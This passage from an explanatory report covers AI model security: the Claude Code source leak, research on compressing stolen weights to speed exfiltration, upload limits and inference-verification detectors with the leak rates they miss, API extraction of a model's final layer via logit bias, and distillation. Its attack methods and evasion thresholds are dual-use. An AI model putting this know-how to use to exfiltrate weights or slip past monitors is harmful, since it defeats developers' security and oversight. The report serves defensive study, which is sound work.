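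The notice affected other repositories because of how GitHub groups copies. A project and its personal copies, called forks, make up a network. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Analytics Insight that the repository it named was in the same network as its own public one. GitHub can apply a notice to an entire network if the network has more than 100 repositories and the sender alleges that all or most of the forks infringe. It had done this with an earlier Anthropic notice, which took down 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). This time Anthropic soon narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others. Copies of the leaked code still kept circulating, and Barbaste and colleagues used one for their July study.

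The rewrites stayed online, and their legal status is unsettled. The traditional way to reproduce software lawfully is a clean room, in which one team writes a specification from the original and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the specification. Jin did both jobs, and Bean Kinney, an American law firm, stresses Jin's direct access to the leaked code. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, thinks claw-code is probably a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that normally needs the owner's permission, but notes that no court has tested the question. More careful rewrites are contentious too. Simon Willison documents how the maintainer of chardet, a free software library, used Claude to rewrite it in an empty repository without access to the old code, and still had to defend the result as independent.

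Anthropic's own copyright claim also has a weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and the US Copyright Office registers works containing AI-generated material only for what a human contributed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* adds that it is unclear how an owner would prove in court that someone had copied the human part. The law firm Reed Smith notes that trade-secret claims are independent of copyright. They avoid the question of authorship, but Anthropic would have to argue that code it had published itself was still a secret.

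Criminals took advantage of the publicity within 24 hours. Trend Micro found GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" code but delivered Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The same group had apparently been running the scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 other products. Of 104 GitHub repositories with related names that appeared in the week after the leak, Trend Micro confirmed only two as malicious.

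### Checking releases and keeping secrets out of them

The simplest way to prevent this kind of leak is to stop generating source maps for public releases, or to keep them on an internal server where developers can still use them to investigate crashes. But developers can get a setting wrong, and a list of files to exclude only works if someone thinks of every kind of file that shouldn't be released. A list of files to include is safer because the program fails in testing if a necessary file is missing, whereas a forgotten exclusion goes unnoticed until an outsider finds it.

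The company should also check the finished package, since that is what customers receive. An automatic test can open it before publication and block the release if it contains a source map or original source files, or if it has suddenly grown. Such a test would easily have caught a 59.8-megabyte map. Cherny's team responded to the leak by automating more of the release process, which reduces the chance of human error, but the wrong file can still be published if nothing checks the contents. After the leak of February 2025, Anthropic already had good reason to add such a test. If the map did point to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, requiring a login there would have added a second barrier.

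Some secrets, most clearly passwords and access keys, should never be in the package, because customers can eventually read anything that runs on their own machines. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in web applications, explains why ordinary scanners miss these credentials. Some scanners examine the source code before it is bundled, while others probe the running website for weaknesses without searching the files it sends out. Developers therefore need to scan the shipped files as well.

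Unreleased features are harder to keep private. Anthropic's build process removed some internal code from the public version, including most of a module that hides code names, but the source map contained the files as they were before the removal. Keeping such features in a separate repository until launch would have protected them, but would have made them harder to test with the rest of the product. Anthropic could also run more of the harness on its own servers, although the part that edits a customer's files has to run where the files are.

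## Copied weights: an experiment in compressing a model before theft

The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up nearly 100,000 times as much space as the file that exposed Claude Code's source. This size helps protect them, because someone who breaks into the server running the model still has to transfer the weights out before anyone stops it. The more a thief can compress the weights first, the weaker that protection is.

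*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests compressing a model before theft, using small models whose weights are public. It assumes that the attacker already controls a server and can read the weights on it, which is far more access than a customer gets through an API. The attacker can't carry a disk out of the building, so they have to send the data over the network, hidden in the server's answers to users.

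### Why a thief can accept a damaged copy

Compressing a model usually means storing each weight less precisely. Developers often round 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits so the model needs less memory and runs faster. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) describes 4-bit compression as well established and 2-bit compression as maturing. Below one bit per weight, a file can't hold even a plus or minus sign for every weight, so it has to describe weights in groups.

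The more a developer compresses a model, the more mistakes it makes. A company that serves customers can't tolerate many mistakes, and it needs the model to run quickly in compressed form. A thief needs the file to be small only during the transfer, and can then take as long as necessary to expand it to full precision and train the model until it recovers. This costs far less than training from scratch, because the damaged weights retain much of the original training.

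Brown and colleagues compress a model by dividing its weights into short groups and replacing each group with the closest match from a shared list. The compressed file then needs only the list and the position of each match. They repair the expanded model by training it on general text and then on examples of instructions and good answers.

### What the repaired models could do

The researchers measured the damage from compression with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they used AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run while compressed.

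| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed and repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The repair used 1 billion tokens, one 7,000th of the 7 trillion used in the original training, according to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. If the same proportion were enough for a model whose final training run cost $100 million, the repair would cost about $14,000. Brown and colleagues gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6%, no better than guessing. The knowledge needed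 for the test must therefore have come from the compressed file rather than the repair.

The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The MMLU score also overstates the copy's quality. On ordinary web text, the repaired model assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original.

Qwen2-7B did much worse. At about 1.5 bits, it beat AQLM by 14.5 points but scored 22 points below the uncompressed model and lost about half of its lead over guessing. It also scored lower than the repaired copy of Qwen2-1.5B, whose compressed file was about a sixth of the size, so a thief would have done better to take the smaller file. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger model because its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the smaller model's total. A longer repair might have closed much of the gap. At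 3 bits, the method had no advantage over AQLM.

Other research supports the idea that training can make up for very low precision. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) compressed Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one bit. Two methods without further training left the models nearly unusable, while a method that trained them kept their performance fairly strong. But this training starts from the full-precision model, so a thief would have to do it inside the victim's data centre.

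AQLM is also a rather old baseline. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 0.8 bits beat an earlier method by five percentage points, and its models are meant to run in compressed form. A thief could use such methods too, so the danger does not depend on the technique Brown and colleagues chose.

### From small models to large ones

Brown and colleagues claim compression of 16 to 100 times in their summary, and suggest in the main text that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The evidence for these higher figures is much weaker. They measured the average squared difference between the compressed and original weights of Llama-3-70B, but lacked the resources to fully test what the compressed model could do.

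Closeness is a poor substitute for such tests. The average squared difference is small whenever the weights themselves are small numbers, as they tend to be in wider models, and a file full of zeros could score well. Information theory offers a rough check. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², the smallest average squared error possible with R bits per weight would be

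σ² × 2^(−2R)

At 1.15 bits, this leaves an error of 20% of the variance, which further training might plausibly repair. At 0.1 bits, it leaves 87%. Real weights are not completely random, so a good method can beat these figures, but the weights would have to be extraordinarily structured for 0.1 bits to reproduce them faithfully.

Facts also take up space. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in controlled experiments that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model that used its full capacity would hold at least 140 billion bits of facts. At 0.1 bits per parameter, its compressed file would have room for 7 billion bits, or 5% of the 140 billion. Few models may be full, and the repair would restore facts that are common in the new training text, but most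 rare facts, which are part of what makes a large model worth stealing, would be lost.

A theoretical paper, *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), puts the limit even higher, at 1.58 bits, enough to give each weight one of three values. But it concerns models that keep their low-precision weights, whereas the thief returns the weights to full precision before repairing them, so it doesn't rule out the result at 1.15 bits.

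There is better evidence that large models in general tolerate compression well. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) measured test scores and found that Llama-3-70B lost performance more slowly than the 8-billion-parameter version as precision fell. Brown and colleagues saw a similar trend in how closely the copied weights matched the originals across the Pythia models, a family built for research. For the smallest of these, they also measured how well the repaired copy predicted text. Their paper's main text puts the sharp drop in quality at around 0.1 bits, but the graph's caption puts it at 0.5 to 0.6.

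All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, partly because the project goes back to an earlier workshop paper. That paper, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed no more than 16-fold compression. A developer deciding how to protect a large model can sensibly assume that a capable thief could compress it to about one bit per parameter, but the results do not justify planning around 0.1 bits.

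### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the duration of a theft, T, by dividing the size of the compressed file by the rate at which data leaks out:

T = (M × c) / R

M is the size of the uncompressed model, R is the leak rate, and c is the fraction of the file left after compression. (The paper describes c as a reduction factor, but the formula works only if c is the fraction that remains, such as 1/16.) If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief gets the whole file with probability

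(1 − p)^T

where T is in days. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and a thief can use the full 10 megabits a second that an egress limit allows. At 16 bits per parameter, the file is 16 trillion bits and takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days, to leave. The table assumes a 10% chance of detection each day.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Chance that the theft succeeds | Limit that restores 18.5 days |
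|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 14% | 10 megabits a second |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 61% | 2.5 megabits a second |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 1.2 days | 89% | 0.625 megabits a second |

The limit has to fall by the same factor as the file, so a defender who expects compression to one bit must cut the limit to a sixteenth. To get the same effect without changing the limit, the defender would have to raise the daily chance of detection from 10% to about 81%. The 4-bit row matters because, as Brown and colleagues note, many companies already serve their models at 4 or 8 bits. A thief who finds a 4-bit copy on the server starts from that row and gains only a factor of four by compressing it to one bit.

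The paper gives the example of an attacker who uses 200,000 accounts to steal a model like GPT-4, which it assumes has 1.8 trillion parameters. If the accounts receive only text, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, while stealing a copy compressed to half a bit per parameter would take 188. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.3% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it. At the same daily chance of detection, the attacker would then succeed 89% of the time even without compression.

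The formula leaves out several things that could help the defender. The chance of detection in it stays the same however much data the attacker sends, although larger transfers are usually easier to spot. It also omits the computing power needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which someone might notice. A smaller file would still help the thief if detection depended on the amount of data rather than the number of days, since there would be less to send.

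### Limiting what leaves the data centre

Developers can control the leak rate more directly than any other part of the formula. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. Anthropic already limits outgoing data as a security measure, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

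Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A strong version would use a building with a single entrance and outgoing cables that can physically carry only a small amount of data. Several independently built devices would count the data passing through them. Counting is simpler than inspecting the traffic for stolen material, so less can go wrong. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that the approach could cheaply force thieves to attack the building itself, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful layer of defence.

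The difficulty is that answers to customers have to leave too. Greenblatt hoped that a top model's total output over its lifetime would not be much larger than its weights. In his example, a future model writes a short book for every person on earth, and the compressed text takes up only a tenth as much space as the weights. A thief who compressed the weights another tenfold would shrink them to the size of the text.

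*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit high enough to let all that text through would delay a thief by about a day. A commenter thought both figures might now be between 1 and 10 terabytes. The one-day estimate is a worst case, because a thief who used the whole allowance would leave every customer without an answer, and someone would soon notice.

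Developers can set a tighter limit if they compress the answers. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each word of the answer. Words that it predicts well take almost no data to send, and the outer copy restores the text exactly. Rinberg and colleagues adapted the weaker model to common topics and reduced real chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size. If the reader needs only the meaning, the main model can first rewrite its answer more briefly, which reduced solutions to maths and programming problems to about 3 or 4% of their original size.

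Applying these figures to the worked example shows how hard it is to slow the theft of compressed weights. The company's answers total one terabyte a day, or about 93 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would block most of them unless the company compressed them tenfold. Even with that limit, a thief with a one-bit copy could finish in 1.2 days. To make the theft take 18.5 days again, the company would have to compress its answers almost 150-fold and lower the limit to match.

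Only one method in the paper goes that far, a version of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, and the large model inside corrects it by answering ten yes-or-no questions. This recovered 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. According to the blog post, the scheme is not ready for production.

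A simpler measure, which Brown and colleagues suggest, is to generate images, voice and video on different servers from the language model. Those media need far more bandwidth than text, so the developer can set a much lower limit on the data leaving the language model's servers if they send only text.

### Changing or marking the weights

Developers can also try to make the weights harder to steal. Brown and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty for patterns shared between rows of its weights, because compression exploits such patterns. The penalty made the compressed file only 3–10% larger. In the worked example, a file 10% larger would lower the thief's chance of success from 89% to 87%.

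Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. In each attention layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, two matrices of weights, W_Q and W_K, affect the result only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. The server can therefore transform one matrix and apply the opposite transformation to the other without changing the product. Pieces of the file that leak on different days then shouldn't fit together, but an attacker can use the unchanged product to bring them back into a common form. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer and recovered useful weights with only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the experiment shows a serious weakness in the defence but doesn't break it completely. Adding noise to the weights made the reconstruction nearly 50% less accurate and lowered the MMLU score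 by 6%, but Brown and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to filter out this kind of noise.

*CloakLM* (2026) rearranges the weights in a chip's memory while the model runs and reports that this makes reconstruction much harder without slowing the model. The defence is aimed at attackers who tap the memory or the connections between chips, for example at a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. It would probably do less against an attacker who controls the server's software, because that software needs the weights' locations to run the model.

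A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The developer slightly alters some of the weights so that they encode a short message, such as the time and the server on which the copy was running. An error-correcting code lets the developer read the message even if part of it has changed. Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit mark to one layer in a tenth of a second and recovered it without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. They consider this the most attractive of the three defences they tested because it takes little compute and is fairly robust.

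The tests were too mild to show that the mark would survive the theft described in the same paper. The thief's repair came after heavy compression and used 1 billion tokens, over 800 times as many as the mark survived in the tests. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The developer needs access to the suspect weights to look for it, so a thief who keeps them on private machines is unlikely to be caught this way.

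### Checking answers by recomputing them

A compromised server can leak weights through its responses only if it returns something other than what the model would have written. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking for such differences in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose almost exactly the same tokens. In their experiments, rounding differences between runs could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens, which leaves little room for hidden data.

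The system records every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample. Checking takes less computation than answering, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, a theft that would have taken about one day would take more than 200 days.

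That calculation treats the weights as incompressible. A thief who shrank the file to a tenth of its size would need 20 days instead of 200. The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates, 1% in the summary and 0.01% in the main text, which is a large difference for a service that produces billions of tokens a day. The method assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the trusted server or the records, can't predict which answers it will check, and has no other way to send data out. It detects suspicious answers but stops them only if the developer holds each answer back until the check is complete.

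The 2025 paper left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 detector with the alarm set to go off at the first token it rated dangerous. It raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams of answers and missed every stream from a simple attack. Their own method adds up weaker evidence over many answers, giving more weight to differences that rounding can't easily explain. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that the traffic and the servers stay as they were when the developer set it up. In tests on four models, it raised no false alarms and caught the simple attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

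An attacker who knows the seeds and leaks data very slowly is harder to catch. On two of the four models, the new method missed nearly all such leaks within the 250 answers of each test. The fastest leak it never caught carried 0.03 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that rates this low could adequately slow the theft of a whole model, though not of small secrets such as passwords. Compression weakens this protection. A company that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day produces about 500 billion tokens daily. If all its servers leaked at 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm, stealing the model in the worked example would take nearly three years at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 66 days at one bit.

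## Part of the weights recovered through an API: the 2024 last-layer extraction

Unlike the thief in the compression experiment, a customer who uses a model through its API can't read the weights. Even so, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in API fees, as they report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model. Those two models are now obsolete and providers have blocked the easiest form of the attack, but the mathematics behind it applies to almost every current language model.

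### How lists of scores reveal the final layer

Before a model chooses its next token, its layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers called the internal vector. The length of this vector is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has numbers, so the scores can't vary independently of one another. Llama-3-70B, for example, calculates 128,256 scores from 8,192 numbers.

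A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five words shows why this matters. Each word has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first internal number plus the second weight times the second internal number.

| Word | Weights (secret) | Prompt A, internal vector (1, 2) | Prompt B, internal vector (3, 1) | Prompt C, internal vector (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
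| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| tree | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| rain | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

An outsider who sees only the scores will notice that list C is the sum of lists A and B. Every further prompt will produce a mixture of A and B, such as three times A minus half of B, because the model has only two internal numbers to vary. A list of five unrelated numbers would almost never be such a mixture. The outsider can therefore collect lists until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent lists, called the rank, equals the model's width.

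The same lists reveal the final layer, with one ambiguity. Columns A and B give each word a pair of numbers: (1, 3) for cat, (2, 1) for dog, (3, 4) for fish and so on. These are not the true weights, but they are related to each other in the same way. In both versions, fish is cat plus dog, and tree is twice cat minus dog. A model with the false weights and suitably adjusted internal vectors would produce exactly the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which version is real. In symbols, the outsider obtains

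W × G

where G is an unknown square matrix, in this case the internal vectors of prompts A and B side by side. This is what it means to recover a layer "up to a linear transformation". In Llama-3-70B, G would have 67 million entries, compared with 1.05 billion weights in the layer.

Computers round their results, so the lists never match perfectly. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that sorts the independent patterns in a table by size, and looked for the point where the size suddenly drops. This gave the width to within one for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

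### What the researchers recovered

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. A customer could use this setting to bring other tokens into the top five, correct for the bias, and so reconstruct the whole list. The reconstructed list gave only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, but this was enough for the extraction.

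OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

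The researchers extracted the full last layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. After they accounted for the unknown matrix G, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently discovered the same weakness. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 but estimated the true figure at about 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty data can only make the measurement too high. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights at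 a time.

### Why one layer is not a working copy

The final layer makes up about 1.5% of the weights in Llama-3-70B. The other layers turn text into the internal vector, and without them the final layer has nothing to multiply. The rank argument doesn't apply to those layers because it relies on the last step before the probabilities being a plain multiplication. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, which break the pattern of simple mixtures. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say a direct extension of their method would probably not recover a whole model.

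The width helps a competitor guess the size and cost of a rival's model, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that it would not help the competitor improve its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but considered the result important because it showed that exact extraction from a commercial model was possible.

Removing even part of the remaining ambiguity in the final layer is very expensive. Nearly all models scale the internal vector just before the final layer so that its length is practically constant. The possible vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which the final layer stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. Someone who knew the exact shape of the ellipse would know the layer up to a rotation, which leaves about half as many unknown numbers as there are in G. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson,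 Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated the API fees at about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo's prices. They fitted the ellipse for a model with 1 million parameters. Fitting it for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used, although that is a rough extrapolation from much smaller cases.

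Researchers have since recovered parts of inner layers, but with access that an ordinary customer doesn't have. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied small transformer image classifiers. They assumed that an attacker could send any numbers directly into one block inside the model and read its raw output, as might happen if a company ran different parts of a model on different machines. By measuring how the output curved as the input changed, they recovered the directions of most of the block's first set of weights. They used these to build a substitute block and trained its remaining weights to match the original block's outputs. With the substitute, the classifier agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

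The method needs 2d² + 1 queries for each point it measures, where d is the block's input width. Each point took 8,193 queries in the experiment, where d was 64, and would need about 134 million at Llama-3-70B's width of 8,192. The experiment is a good reason not to expose a model's inner blocks to outsiders, but it doesn't make it much easier to extract a large language model through a normal API.

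### How providers restricted scores

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to the researchers' blog post, both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this method.

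Providers had several other options, each of which would take something away from legitimate users or cost the provider money. The table summarises those that Carlini and colleagues considered.

| Measure | Effect on the extraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers can no longer steer the model's choice of words this way |
| Let customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores | Prevents it | Customers can exclude words but not favour them |
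| Allow bias or log probabilities, but not both together | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't compare the probabilities of options they choose |
| Limit the number of bias queries for each prompt | Hides the width if the limit is low enough | The provider has to pool records of all customers' queries, which harms privacy |
| Add noise to the scores | Prevents it if there is enough noise | The scores are less accurate |
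| Redesign the final layer | Prevents it | A larger, less efficient model |

OpenAI's change broke some customers' software. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user reports that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer affected the log probabilities. The user had been using a strong bias to make the API return the log probabilities of a few chosen tokens, which is a convenient way to measure, for instance, how confident a model is in each answer to a multiple-choice question. Around the same time, OpenAI lengthened the list of log probabilities from five to 20, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* The longer list made up for part of the loss, but customers still couldn't see the log probability of a token outside the top 20.

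Hiding scores also makes it harder to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the pattern in the scores identifies a model. If the scores change but the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the pattern changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. Outsiders could use this to detect unannounced updates, or a company that sells someone else's open model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues thought these benefits outweighed the harm and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. This was reasonable because one layer is of so little use to a thief, but it assumed that nobody would find a way to exploit the scores further.

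Providers might be able to keep offering scores if they add noise to them, but simple kinds of noise are easy to defeat. If the noise is different every time, an attacker can repeat a question and average the results. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues found that about 40 repetitions were enough to weaken the protection. Noise sorted to preserve the ranking of the tokens also failed, because the sorted noise revealed the model's width. They propose calculating the noise from the internal vector with a secret key, so that it changes between questions but not when a question is repeated. Their best version also compresses the scores slightly before adding the noise. It withstood all the attacks they tried and kept text quality high, but a customer who needs accurate probabilities would still get altered ones.

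### What scores still reveal

According to Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper, OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still offered log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. That may understate what was available, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues used log probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 as well as OpenAI's models in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. From the 20 values in a single answer, they could tell which number format a model uses to calculate its scores. GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. This design detail is minor, but it shows that a provider can block one extraction and still leak other facts.

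The final layer may not be completely safe either. Boyle and colleagues report that major models no longer accept the queries used in 2024, but that an attacker can still work out the scores by testing how much bias it takes to change the chosen token. This requires logit bias, which OpenAI still offers on some models. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) finds that the bias feature can also reveal the absolute level of the scores, which exact arithmetic would hide. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a bias can depend on the original score. The method works only for certain number formats and ranges, and the paper describes how to stop the leak without removing the feature.

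Researchers have also studied whether scores could help someone copy the whole model's behaviour. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that the pattern in the toy example extends approximately from single tokens to whole passages. In one experiment, they generated a coherent continuation of a prompt without showing that prompt to the model, a 1-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo. They sent the model only nonsensical prompts and combined the scores it returned. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) then proved that anyone who can query the scores can efficiently learn a model with this structure.

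"Efficiently" here means that the work required grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the model's size, rather than exponentially. Recovering the ellipse also takes a polynomial amount of work, which is still far too much for large models. The learner would also get a different model that behaves similarly, which is closer to training on a model's answers than to recovering its weights. These results give providers a reason to be careful with scores, but they are not evidence that someone could copy a leading model this way today.

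A more immediate risk for providers is that log probabilities can reveal the hidden instructions that a company gives its model, as *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows. An API could reduce such leaks by showing only the order in which the model ranks the tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves that it is computationally hard in general to find weights that impose the same constraints on the rankings as the real ones. The proof doesn't rule out an approximate copy of the final layer.

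### Whether some of the weights help to rebuild the rest

A thief who has part of the weights might be able to train the rest more easily. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues tested this in *DeepSteal* (2021) on image classifiers much smaller than today's language models. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, had about 8% of the training images and had used a hardware flaw to obtain some of the bits that stored the weights.

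Each weight was stored in eight bits. The leading bit shows which half of the possible range a weight lies in, and each further bit narrows the range. The researchers trained a new model and penalised any weight that moved away from the middle of its known range. When they had all eight bits of a weight, they fixed it at its true value. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the same images without any leaked bits.

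| Classifier and task | Accuracy without the leak | Accuracy with the leak | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ten kinds of object | 72.7% | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| VGG-11, ten kinds of object | 70.9% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNeXt-50, 100 kinds of object | 32.8% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

For ResNet-18 on the ten-object task, the leak closed about 80% of the accuracy gap between a substitute trained without it and the original. Most of this gain came from the leading bits. With only the leading bits of 90% of the weights, less than an eighth of the stored data, the substitute reached 88.7% accuracy. At an earlier stage of the leak, about half of the leading bits raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 77.0%. On the traffic signs, the leak made little difference because the images alone were enough to train a good classifier.

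The comparison may overstate the leak's value to a thief who can train well from limited data. Rakin and colleagues also cite MixMatch, a better way of training with few labelled images, which reached 93.2% on a related architecture without leaked bits. Their own method reached 90.4% on that architecture. They suggest combining the two, which might do better still.

The researchers also used the leak-trained substitute to attack the original model, ResNet-18, by designing slightly altered images to fool it. ResNet-18's accuracy was 1.9% on these images, compared with 62.6% on images designed with the substitute trained without the leak. Part of the weights can therefore help someone defeat a model's safeguards even if it doesn't give them a very good copy.

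The bits leaked in DeepSteal, like the compressed weights in the previous section, were a rough record of every layer, so they guided the training of the whole network. The final layer of a language model is an accurate record of only one small part, so DeepSteal doesn't suggest that it would be as helpful. A thief could attach it to a new model with the same width and vocabulary, and training could adapt the other layers to fit the unknown matrix G. But in a model like Llama-3-70B, they would still have to train the other 98.5% of the weights from scratch.

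## Behaviour copied by training on answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A customer can't recover a whole model's weights through an API, but they can distil the model by training another one on its answers. During 2026, Anthropic and three US government agencies accused a total of eight Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. Egress limits slow the theft of weights but don't help against distillation, because the copier takes only text that the developer meant to send.

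### How distillation works

The copier starts with prompts that cover the ability they want, such as thousands of programming problems. They send these to the teacher model and save its answers. They then filter out wrong answers so that their own model doesn't learn the mistakes. They can run code against tests, compare maths results with known solutions, or have another model grade answers that are harder to check. Finally, they train their own model, the student, on the remaining prompts and answers.

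The student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, as in ordinary training. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

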